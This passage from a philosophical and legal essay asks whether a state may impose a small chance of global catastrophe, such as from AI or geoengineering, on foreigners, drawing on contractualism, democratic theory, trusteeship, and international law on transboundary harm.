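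Pedestrians are free to drive too, and letting everyone drive works because a careless driver can kill only a few people. Peru's freedom to run a project of its own does not justify the developing state's project in the same way. If each of the world's roughly 195 countries ran one such project, the chance that at least one of them killed everyone would be almost 2 per cent. Nearly everybody would be worse off if countries imposed such risks on each other, and most countries could not afford to run a project.

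Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and it is hard to apply between countries. A government could say that Peruvians gain from the world economy and that its dangerous project is part of that system. If the project isn't needed for those gains, accepting this argument would excuse almost anything. It is also doubtful that the system is fair. Shue observes in *Global environment and international inequality* that rich and poor states have long dealt with each other mostly on unequal terms.

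### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right if it can be justified to every person by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. It compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. If a doctor can either save Ann's life or cure any number of headaches, she should save Ann, because no one with a headache has as strong a complaint as Ann's. This seems a promising way to stop a government from sacrificing people abroad for a large total gain at home. But when an act involves risk, contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints before or after the outcome.

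Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrates the dispute with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will leave each with a permanently paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about a thousand will die. Scanlon originally judged such choices *ex post*, by their foreseeable outcomes. On this view, doctors should use the first vaccine, because some child is virtually certain to die from the virus if they use the second, and that child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

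Frick judges the choice *ex ante*, by each child's prospects beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the argument by valuing full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, which gives the riskier vaccine an expected value of 9.99 for each child. A doctor who cared only about Ann would choose it for her, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell each of them that she did what was best for them at the time. Scanlon later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

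Rüger rejects the argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, where the cracking glass will disfigure the hostages and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see who is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would save that person. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, the bystander should then let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box, but Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make this right.

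The ex post view also has a problem, because it seems to rule out ordinary driving. People die on almost any large road network, and each of them has a stronger complaint than any driver whom a ban would inconvenience. Fried (2012) goes further in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that nobody can deal with risk without weighing some people's losses against other people's gains.

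For a technology that might kill everyone, the two views are closer than they are for vaccines. The children's risks are independent, so some of a million will almost certainly die. In the invented project everyone lives or dies together, and the chance that anyone dies is only 1 in 10,000. A contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability therefore gets the same figure on both views. One who refuses to discount must treat a remote chance of death like a certain one, which soon leads back to banning everything.

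An ex post contractualist who discounts by probability would object strongly if the technology gave each of the world's 8 billion people a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of death, because about 800,000 people would almost certainly die. She would object much less to a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, which has the same expected toll, though most people would call extinction worse.

Frick's view gives outsiders surprisingly little protection. If all the lives saved are in the developing state, each of its citizens has a 1 in 400 chance of being saved by the technology. Even after subtracting the 1 in 10,000 chance that it kills them, a citizen has a complaint against giving it up that is 24 times as strong as an outsider's complaint against going ahead. There are 7.6 billion outsiders, but they can't add their complaints together. The project would pass as long as it saved more than about 80,000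 people at home, a tenth of what it would need to pass the test of expected value. (*If Contractualism, Then AMF* presses a related point about charity, asking what one could say to a desperately poor person to justify moving money from malaria prevention to the prevention of global catastrophes.)

A contractualist could reply that people have a stronger complaint against someone who kills them than against someone who fails to save them. The first complaint would have to be more than 24 times as strong as the second to change the verdict here. That is a large difference if the duty not to harm is weighed against other considerations, but it would not be a problem for someone who treats that duty as a limit on what we may do.

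### Where the verdicts part

| Test | All million lives saved are in the developing state | The million are spread evenly over the world |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Allowed | Allowed |
| Compensation (Nozick) | Forbidden, unless the state pays outsiders beforehand | Possibly allowed, if a share of the benefit counts as payment |
| Fair exchange (Hansson) | Forbidden | Allowed, if the wider system is fair |
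| Ex ante contractualism (Frick) | Allowed | Allowed |

The theories agree to a fair extent when the people who bear the risk also share the gains. They disagree when the gains stay at home, and in that case Hansson's view seems better. Expected value and Frick's view both allow the state to endanger 7.6 billion people for nothing that benefits them, expected value because it only adds their losses to a total, and Frick's view because it does not count how many people are at risk.

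### When the danger crosses a border

Nationality is not part of any of these tests. Henry Shue considered whether it should matter. His article "Exporting Hazards" (1981) is about companies that move dangerous production to countries with weaker safety rules. US policy on hazardous exports was changing at the time. President Carter had restricted the export of products banned at home, and President Reagan rescinded the order soon after taking office.

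Shue argued that a company has a duty not to harm people abroad, just as it does at home. A firm that leaves out protective equipment to save money harms its workers' health, wherever they live. It can't excuse this by saying that they needed the jobs, since it could have given them the jobs without the danger. Their own government's failure to protect them doesn't give the firm permission to hurt them either.

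A state whose technology endangers the whole world has weaker excuses than the companies Shue describes. The foreign workers at least got wages, and their government had allowed the factory. Peruvians may get nothing from the hypothetical project, and their government cannot keep the danger out.

Shue's argument suggests that, at a minimum, a state should not impose a risk abroad that it would forbid at home. But a worldwide danger can meet this standard and still be unfair. A factory with lower safety standards abroad puts foreigners at greater risk than citizens. The invented project exposes everyone to the same risk, but foreigners receive less of the benefit.

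### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström begins his paper on AI with a taxi stopped at a canal bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and has a 1 per cent chance of killing him, his passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the company's model GPT-5. In Altman's case nobody knows the probability of disaster, and eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, so Häggström thinks he has an even stronger duty of restraint. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because a useful product for many millions of people is worth far more than five minutes. (OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on the paper.)

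A 1 in 10³⁰ chance of global catastrophe would not bother Häggström, since even crossing a street probably carries a greater one. To show how small acts can have such effects, he cites the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. At one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 people, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He gives that figure serious weight but does not declare the risk forbidden because of it alone.

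In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. His own is 2 per cent. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 160 million expected deaths, 200 times as many as in the invented project. His reason is that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from them. To offset the risk he accepts, AI would have to reduce the chance of extinction from other causes by two percentage points. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* argues against probability limits in general because nobody has found a credible way to derive one and because it is implausible to set one without considering the benefits. Aaronson does consider the benefits, but he treats the limit as a matter of individual judgement, and his judgement gives a Peruvian no reason to accept the risk.

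Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each model carries an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, extinction becomes more likely than survival with the 35th model, because 0.98^35 is about 0.49. To keep the total risk to 2 per cent over 35 models, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent. Aaronson stated his limit for AI development as a whole, so the warning applies to people who would use it model by model.

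The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If the danger depends on one unknown fact, such as whether a method of building AI is unsafe, one safe release is evidence that the next will be safe. The total risk could then stay close to 2 per cent. That evidence is weaker when each model is more capable than the last, because the earlier models may have been unable to do much damage.

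Risks add up in the same way across countries. Ten governments could each keep to a limit of 2 per cent and together expose everyone to a risk of about 18 per cent. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much danger they are in from a limit that each state applies only to itself.

### If nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a probability, and for new technologies there is often no good way to estimate one. Häggström himself has declined to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe because he thinks the uncertainties are so large that a calculation could only add false precision. He nevertheless judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages. If nobody can make a trustworthy estimate, no developer can meet his demand for a convincing one, and his demand amounts to a ban until the science improves. Häggström would probably accept a ban, but that is a much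 stronger conclusion than asking developers for better documentation.

A state developing dangerous technology could try to use the same uncertainty to dismiss the risk. Hansson has a good example against this. A man has carefully checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks if she can pull the trigger, he can sensibly say no. He has learned nothing new about the gun, but he now has more to lose if he is wrong.

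Experts can also be wrong about their own figures. If physicists calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, outsiders have to consider that the calculation may contain a mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, and a mistake would mean a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Hansson thinks experts often overlook this when they call the public irrational. Possible mistakes are a particular problem for people abroad, who may have no chance to check the work.

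### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying a very small probability by a very large harm can also give absurd results. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness was reason enough to believe in God, and philosophers have distrusted this kind of reasoning ever since. Häggström gives an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives count, a one in a million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, would give trillions of expected deaths even at 1 in 10³⁰, so taking them literally would rule out even ordinary acts such as crossing a street.

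Häggström now regards future generations as an "impractical detour" in arguments about AI, since the people alive now are reason enough for caution. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, would like to leave such abstractions out of AI policy, although they say they take long-term risks seriously. The invented project does not depend on these abstractions, because it counts only people alive today and 1 in 10,000 is not a tiny probability in Pascal's sense. People wear seat belts on every trip to guard against much smaller risks.

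### The risk of doing without

Giving up a technology can also cause deaths. If a state cancels a project that would have saved a million people, those people die, and some of them may live abroad. Aaronson makes this kind of argument for accepting a 2 per cent risk.

But the state can usually also wait. Suppose the technology would save its million lives at a steady rate over ten years, so that each year of delay would mean 100,000 more deaths. If one more year of safety research would halve the risk, it would prevent 400,000 expected deaths, far more than the delay would cause. The delay would be worthwhile as long as the research removed more than an eighth of the risk. A government that relies on expected value therefore has to compare going ahead now with going ahead later. If it compares going ahead now only with never going ahead, it will overstate the case for going ahead now.

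If a government justifies a risk to people abroad by saying they will benefit, the benefits must also reach them. A cure that only its own citizens can afford does nothing to justify the risk to a farmer in Peru, however many lives it saves.

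## Are people abroad entitled to a say?

Even if a government applied all these tests in private and got the right answer, the farmer in Peru could still complain that nobody had asked him. His complaint is stronger when the right answer is in doubt, because someone then has to decide, and that is usually the government that stands to gain.

### Why consent does not scale

Häggström objects that the head of a leading AI company has not asked his fellow humans for permission. He is applying much the same standard as in surgery, where the surgeon explains the operation and its risks, and the patient may refuse. A patient's refusal can be final because it affects hardly anyone else.

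Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that this standard does not carry over to decisions made for many people at once, such as where to put a chemical plant. If everyone at risk has a veto, one person can stop the project. If only one person in a million objected to a worldwide risk, there would be 8,000 vetoes, some from people who had no real objection and hoped to be paid to withdraw them. If the project can go ahead despite a refusal, the government has only asked for opinions and should not call the result consent.

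A universal veto would also favour leaving things as they are. Someone abroad with a disease the technology could cure never agreed to go without the cure, and a veto would give her no way to object.

A weaker form of Häggström's objection still holds, since a developer that can't get everyone's permission could still ask far more people than it has. Hansson's other criticism of consent suggests what to ask them. A patient can accept or refuse an operation, but people near a planned chemical plant may want a different site or a safer process, and they will get these only if the planners hear from them early. With a dangerous technology, too, much depends on how fast the work goes and who checks it.

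The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong pointed out in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) that consent can be implied by what someone does, as when a boxer accepts being hit by stepping into the ring. Living on Earth doesn't imply consent in the same way, because nobody can choose to live elsewhere. Consent can also be hypothetical, which means that people would agree if they thought about it reasonably. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, describes a principle of this kind from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on which a rule is valid if everyone affected could accept it in rational discussion. Because the discussion doesn't have to take place, a government can apply the principle on its own, and the Peruvian farmer still has no say.

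### A vote for everyone affected

Perhaps people abroad should each have a vote, even if they can't each have a veto. Under the all-affected principle, people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, think many people like it because it is simple. Using it to decide who gets a vote is less simple, as Robert Goodin showed in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007).

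Suppose a country votes on whether to build a technology that would endanger everyone abroad. A rule that gives votes only to people the decision actually affects can't be applied here. People abroad are endangered only if the country votes to build, so officials would need to know the result before they knew who could vote, and the result depends on who votes. Goodin's solution was to include everyone the decision might affect, whichever way it goes.

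This includes a great many people. A government deciding whether to build a bridge could spend the money on vaccines for Malawi instead, so Malawians have an interest in the decision. If the vaccines were never on the agenda, Malawians have an interest in who sets it. Goodin accepted this implication, writing in a passage that Lagerspetz quotes that nearly all human beings should ideally have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

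He knew that nobody could organise this. According to Knowledge Should Be Free's notes on the article (2021), his fallback was a body of international law under which people get compensation when other countries' decisions damage their interests. This could work for a polluted river, but, like Nozick's scheme, it fails for extinction.

Lagerspetz thinks that Goodin's conclusion follows from the principle but defeats its purpose, since people adopted it to decide where one electorate should end and the next begin. Goodin's ideal world has no such boundaries, and in the real world someone still has to draw them by some other rule. Even if the whole world can't vote, the nation isn't necessarily the next best electorate. The reasons against asking everyone may be equally good reasons against asking only Americans.

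These are serious problems for a general theory of democracy, but they matter much less for a technology that could kill everyone, because it is clear who is affected. Everyone on Earth had an interest in whether the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere. Lagerspetz also worries that a million people with nothing at stake could outvote a thousand who have a stake, but that can't happen when everyone's life is at risk. Fung and Gray use the fictional example of a Texan who decides on his own to cool the climate. Under the all-affected principle, he needs to hear from the whole world, not only Texas.

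However, a vote would give some of those people little protection. A scheme might cool the planet to the benefit of most countries but weaken the rains on which one person in five depends. If everyone voted by self-interest, it would pass by four to one. Lagerspetz notes that if people have votes because they have interests at stake, it is hard to see why everyone's vote should count the same. Farmers who depend on the rain could fairly ask for more than one vote each, though agreement on the number is hard to imagine.

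People who already have a vote would also have to agree to share it with people abroad. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, recalls that middle-class men in Britain, once they had won the vote in 1832, were in no hurry to share it with the workers who had backed them. It would be harder to persuade voters to share it with several billion foreigners.

### A vote only for the governed

Many people think a state owes a vote only to those it commands, not to everyone it affects. Philosophers call this the all-subjected principle. Lagerspetz gives the example of Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. On this view, a government that can take someone's property or imprison her owes her a part in making its laws, but a Peruvian can't demand a vote on Swedish tax law because he doesn't have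 to obey it.

In a country cut off from the world, as Goodin says Japan was just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived, it would hardly matter whether the vote went to everyone affected by the laws or everyone subject to them, because they would be the same people. But modern states also make laws for foreigners who have never set foot on their territory. They claim the right to prosecute anyone, anywhere, who forges their currency, and many now claim the same right over anyone who plans terrorism. Goodin concludes that those foreigners should have a vote, at least on those laws.

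This gives a strange result for dangerous technology. A country that forbids Peruvians to forge its banknotes would owe them a say in its forgery law. If the same country built a device that might kill them all, it would owe them no say, because it wouldn't be ordering them to do anything. Yet they can't avoid the device, while they can easily avoid the forgery law by not forging banknotes.

Someone who believes in the all-subjected principle could reply that a vote is the wrong remedy. A man whose neighbour keeps dynamite in the cellar wants it gone, not a vote in the neighbour's household, and the law should have it removed. This reply is good when the danger is large and the technology has no benefits. It is weaker when the risk is small or disputed and the technology might also save lives, because a right not to be killed doesn't specify how small a risk must be to be acceptable. Neighbours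 usually leave that decision to a council they both help elect, but Peru and the United States share no such council.

*Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) reaches a similar view in a different way. It argues that even the best account of what it means to be subject to a law has serious difficulties, and suggests treating the all-subjected principle as one part of the all-affected principle.

### Governments as trustees

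The Israeli lawyer Eyal Benvenisti has proposed something between giving everyone a vote and giving people abroad no say. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he writes that states used to think of themselves as owners of large estates separated by rivers or deserts, but are now more like two hundred families in a crowded apartment block that none of them can leave. A state in this position can still put its own citizens first, but it can't sensibly claim that an action that endangers the others is a private matter.

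Benvenisti gives three grounds for this trusteeship view in *AJIL Symposium*, an online discussion of the article. The first is self-determination. A people is supposed to run its own life, and it can't if foreign governments make many of the decisions that shape that life. The second is that all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners worse than citizens needs to justify this to them. The third is that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps others out of its territory owes them an explanation.

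The duties that follow are small because Benvenisti did not want to place global burdens on states before there was a fair way to share them. A government must consider foreigners' interests when it makes policy. It must let the people affected speak during the process, and be answerable to them to some extent. It must accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. It doesn't have to give them a vote or a veto, or weigh their interests equally with its citizens'. These duties hold even if other governments neglect theirs, though a government may take that neglect into account in deciding what to do.

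In 1945 the United States would have failed the first of these duties, since nobody in its government seems to have had the job of thinking about foreigners. It could have secretly appointed someone to do this, but it could not have let foreigners speak for themselves without telling them about the bomb. An official who argued for them in secret would have been better than nobody, but Lagerspetz would not call this participation. He says that people appointed to speak for future generations don't truly represent them, because future generations can't authorise anyone to do so. The same is true of an official speaking for foreigners who have never heard of him. The duty to hear outsiders is therefore weakest in weapons programmes, where they may need it most.

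The duty to accommodate foreigners when the state loses nothing by it is also weaker than it sounds. A government might lose little by publishing a risk estimate, but it always loses something by giving up or even delaying a valuable technology. Benvenisti says that a state may have to accept losses in a catastrophe. If he means only that states should help after an earthquake, the exception doesn't apply here. If he also means catastrophes that the state itself might cause, and it would be odd to leave them out, the exception covers nearly everything in this dispute and the trusteeship view becomes much more demanding.

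In his own *AJIL Symposium* comment, McCrudden, another human rights lawyer, likes the aim but doubts the foundations. He thinks Benvenisti asserts that everyone has equal moral worth without explaining why, which makes it hard to tell what follows from that claim. Benvenisti also sometimes writes as if humanity had once given states their territory on conditions, and McCrudden sees no evidence that this ever happened. The duties are also more demanding than they look, since they would apply to every government decision that might harm someone abroad. McCrudden's example is Britain's dispute over prisoners' voting rights. British politicians who defied the European Court of Human Rights may have encouraged worse governments to defy it too, but he isn't persuaded that Benvenisti has shown why those politicians had to consider that risk.

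Most of this criticism does not affect the case of a dangerous technology. McCrudden observes that writers on duties to foreigners more often start from a duty not to violate their human rights, and every list of human rights includes a right to life. A person can reject Benvenisti's theory because it covers the British debate on prisoners and still think that a government should hear from people abroad whom its technology might kill.

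### Empire and the word "trustee"

Trusteeship has a bad history. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel held that the earth belongs to all mankind and that rulers must therefore use their land well. He then argued that crowded Europeans could lawfully settle land that "savages" were not using constantly. In 1885 the European powers that shared out Africa in Berlin professed concern for Africans' moral and material well-being. The *Introduction* (2015) to a collection of articles on Benvenisti's theory says that trusteeship was part of the brutal imperialism of past centuries, and that most scholars and politicians therefore dropped the idea for decades.

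On August 9, 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, President Truman said of the atomic bomb in a radio address that Americans must become "trustees of this new force" and direct it to the service of mankind. He may well have meant it, but he had appointed himself to the role, and nobody abroad had any right to check how he carried it out.

In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2015) answers that people misunderstand what a trustee is. We hand things over to trustees when we can't check on them, which is a reason to distrust them, so trustees must prove that they are acting in our interest. He prefers the tainted word "trusteeship" to a cleaner one such as "stewardship" because it reminds people of the abuse. In the symposium he had also argued that empires used the idea to justify interfering in other people's affairs, while his version gives outsiders a little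 influence over the powerful.

That is a good answer to the objection about the word but only half an answer to the one about power, since an unsupervised trustee can still claim to serve humanity. Benvenisti agrees that someone must find ways to monitor the trustees, but it is an open question who could monitor a government that doesn't want to be monitored.

The American legal philosopher David Luban takes the idea further in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace* (2018). He argues that states have a "responsibility to humanity", which includes working together against dangers that no state can control alone, such as pandemics and cheap new weapons. He thinks the charge of colonialism fails because every state would be both a trustee and a beneficiary, so no state would be another's ward. This is true in principle. Haiti would owe the United States the same consideration that the United States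 owes Haiti, as McCrudden points out, although the United States can do far more to Haiti than Haiti can do to it.

Luban also asks what happens when duties to humanity demand a lot of a state. He answers briefly that a state's own people are part of humanity, and that they and their grandchildren will suffer too if nobody controls the danger. This gives a government a reason to take some care, but not enough, because self-interest covers only its own citizens' share of the deaths in a worldwide disaster. Luban needs the other deaths to count for their own sake, which enlightened self-interest can't establish.

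Luban considers what happens if voters refuse, and replies that democracies have no general right to do whatever a majority wants. A majority can't lawfully vote for a war of aggression, and he would like states' responsibilities to humanity to gradually become law of the same kind. His argument seems right for flagrant cases, but it is less comfortable when the majority is being asked to give up a cure to avoid a risk that experts dispute.

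The International Court of Justice also used the phrase in its 2025 opinion on climate change, which calls present generations "trustees of humanity", as International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) reports. In an essay whose abstract appeared in International Law Reporter (2026), Benvenisti calls this a striking convergence with his theory and argues that the opinion supports it in several respects. The resemblance is partly verbal, because the Court was describing what people alive today owe to those not yet born, while Benvenisti's theory concerns what governments owe to foreigners. Völkerrechtsblog's *Custom Entrenchment Interpretation* adds that the Court used the underlying principle only as a guide to reading other rules, not as a source of duties in its own right.

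### A balloon in Sweden

Some of these ideas have already had a small test in solar geoengineering. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the haze it left in the upper atmosphere cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Aircraft could do the same by spraying reflective particles, and one country could afford to do it alone. Rainfall might change in ways that hurt some regions, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had held back would return within years.

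In 2021 a Harvard team planned to launch a balloon near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, as part of a project called SCoPEx. The first flight would only have tested the equipment. Later ones might have released up to two kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, to see how the particles behaved. That February the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Sámi people of the region, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to object that the project had booked a flight without talking to the Sámi or the Swedish public. They also thought the technology was too dangerous to develop and a distraction from cutting emissions. In March Harvard's advisory committee recommended putting off the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation pulled out. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without launching any flights.

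The Sámi had almost no claim under the strict version of the all-affected principle, since a balloon carrying no particles would have done nothing to them. They mostly objected to where the research might lead, and the looser version gave them, and everyone else, a claim to be heard about that. A farmer in Bangladesh who might one day benefit from a cooler summer had as much at stake, but no one wrote to Harvard on his behalf. The Sámi got a hearing partly because they lived near the launch site, which is unrelated to the technology's eventual effects.

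The Saami Council was entitled to speak up. Harvard could have talked to people in northern Sweden before it chose the site, which would have taken little effort. Such consultation clearly falls under the duties that Benvenisti calls minimal. The *Introduction* to the articles on his theory also describes a proposal by Evan Fox-Decent and Ian Dahlman that states be required to consult indigenous peoples about decisions that affect their lands.

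Outsiders disagree among themselves about solar geoengineering. In 2023, African environment ministers called for an international agreement not to use it, while scientists in several developing countries have been studying how it would affect their regions and want the research to continue.

Work on cooling the planet continued after the Harvard flight was stopped. An American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022 without asking anybody there, and the Mexican government announced a ban the following January. In October 2025 Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particle, announced that it had raised $60 million. It says it would deploy the particle only for governments. A British state agency, ARIA, committed about £57 million in 2025 to research that includes small outdoor experiments, with local people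 consulted beforehand. Going into 2026, no government had begun to cool the planet, and none had said how it would consult the rest of the world if it wanted to. Consulting local people is a reasonable way to approve an experiment with a few kilograms of dust, but not to approve cooling the planet.

### What the Global South can do about AI

Advanced AI raises the same issue on a larger scale. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few rich countries and China do most of the development, while more than 130 countries in the Global South will have to live with the results. The paper lists human extinction among the dangers, but most of it is about harms that could come well before that. Countries that have grown by selling cheap labour could lose the work to machines in richer countries. Civil wars could become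 deadlier, and dictators could become harder to remove.

These arguments give people abroad a claim even if AI never threatens anyone's life, because a government may have helped decide how millions of them will earn a living. Under the all-affected principle, that is plainly enough to entitle them to a say. Duties not to harm support their claim less strongly, since a company that automates its call centre does not obviously wrong the people in Manila who used to answer its phones.

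Abungu and colleagues urge everyone who cares about people in these countries to use whatever influence they have. In an earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan argued that countries such as India and Singapore, and certain coalitions, could have a good deal of influence on efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe. They thought it a mistake that most work on prevention considers only the United States, China and Europe. Three of their four reasons for thinking other countries could matter concern how companies build and use advanced models, and the fourth concerns the part developing countries have played in making international rules.

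Their examples include Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, which the 2024 paper excludes from the Global South, and India, whose market no AI company wants to lose. A country's influence depends on what it can withhold, which has little to do with how much it stands to suffer. Malawi, for example, has as good a claim to be heard as India but much less to bargain with.

Coalitions are the best hope for countries in Malawi's position. The Court issued its opinion on climate change because Vanuatu, a Pacific state with about 300,000 people, campaigned for years to have it requested. Vanuatu could not have forced any large country to cut its emissions, but it persuaded more than 130 governments to co-sponsor the request.

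## What does international law already require?

A state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm beyond its borders. This duty is customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. The duty is much older than concern about the climate, and the judges who answered Vanuatu's request could build on it. Courts developed it in disputes over physical dangers, and nobody knows for certain how far it extends to software.

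### From a smelter to a bomb test

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitrators, who held in their final decision in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada was held responsible even though a private company owned the smelter. The International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers that helps the United Nations write down and develop international law, quotes the arbitrators' order that the smelter "refrain from causing any damage through fumes" in Washington.

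The *Trail Smelter* arbitration is the most famous precedent, but it does little for people facing a new danger. Canada had already agreed to pay for past damage, the harm had gone on for years, and the arbitrators required clear proof of it. Before the Trinity test, Peruvians could not have shown any injury, and if the test had ignited the atmosphere, they would not have survived to bring a claim.

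In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about a minefield in its waters. Two British destroyers had hit mines there in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that Albania must have known about them because it watched that coast so closely. The judges based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity". They also held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. The word "knowingly" limits this duty. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that the Court did not treat finding the source of harm on a state's territory as proof that the state knew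 of it.

The court cases most similar to the Trinity test ended without a ruling on whether the testing was lawful. France had been testing nuclear bombs in the air over its Pacific atolls since 1966, and fallout drifted as far as Australia and New Zealand. Both countries took France to the International Court of Justice in May 1973. Australia argued that fallout landing on its soil without its consent violated its sovereignty. France considered the amounts negligible and refused to appear. In June the judges ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries until the cases ended. France tested again that summer and the next.

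In 1974 French leaders announced publicly that after that year's tests they would only test underground. That December, nine of the fifteen judges at the International Court of Justice held that these announcements legally bound France, so there was nothing left to decide. Australia got the end to atmospheric testing it had asked for, but the Court never ruled on whether a state may scatter fallout over other countries. France had also withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in January 1974, which made it much harder for anyone to bring such a case against it again.

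### The Commission's rules for hazardous activities

The International Law Commission spent more than twenty years writing general rules. Pemmaraju, who led the last years of the work, explains in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the Commission took up the subject in 1978 because its existing work covered only wrongful acts. Running a nuclear plant or launching a rocket is lawful but can still do great damage in a neighboring country. The Commission adopted nineteen articles in 2001, but the UN General Assembly only took note of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on the articles, so they bind states only where they match customary law.

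The International Law Commission's rules apply to any lawful activity with a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm", where risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The range runs from a high probability of significant but not disastrous harm to "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The rules exclude a very low probability of merely significant harm, because otherwise they would cover almost every activity. They clearly cover a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The Commission did not say how unlikely a disaster must be to fall outside the rules, so it is unclear how they would treat a chance of one in a billion.

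Risk in this sense depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, there was no risk, but a government that overlooked or underestimated a danger can't plead ignorance. Under these rules, the United States would have had at least some difficulty defending the Trinity test, even though the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere.

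Suppose a company wanted to carry out the invented project in a state that followed the articles. It would need the government's permission before starting and again before any major change. The government could not decide until someone had assessed the possible harm abroad. The company could do the assessment itself, as companies normally do, but an authority chosen by the government would have to evaluate it, and the government would be responsible for that authority's conclusions. If the assessment found a significant risk, the government would have to notify every state likely to be affected, which in this case means all of them. It would also have to send them the technical information behind the assessment, including its own analysis. It would then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding.

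Any of those states could ask for consultations, and both sides would have to look for a fair balance of their interests. The Commission listed factors for them to consider, without ranking them, including the size of the risk, the value of the activity to the state that hosts it, and how much each side will pay towards precautions. The list also includes the standards that the complaining states apply to similar work at home, which could weaken a complaint from a rival running the same kind of project with fewer safeguards.

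If the talks fail, the project may go ahead. The Commission stated that affected states have no veto, partly because one of them might block an agreement in bad faith. The government has to take their interests into account, but it makes the decision. Peru would therefore get information, half a year to study it and serious talks, which is close to what the trusteeship view demands and far more than anyone offered Peru in 1945. The information may be incomplete, because Article 14 lets a government withhold data vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith in providing what it can. Both a weapons programme and an AI company would have obvious reasons to use that exception.

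### How much care is enough

A state that goes ahead must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, or at least to make it as unlikely as possible. Lawyers judge its efforts by due diligence, a standard that requires proper care but does not guarantee the result. The International Law Commission described this as the care expected of a good government, and expected much more care for extremely hazardous activities than for ordinary ones. The standard is awkward for technology that could cause human extinction, because a government could meet it in full and the extinction could still happen.

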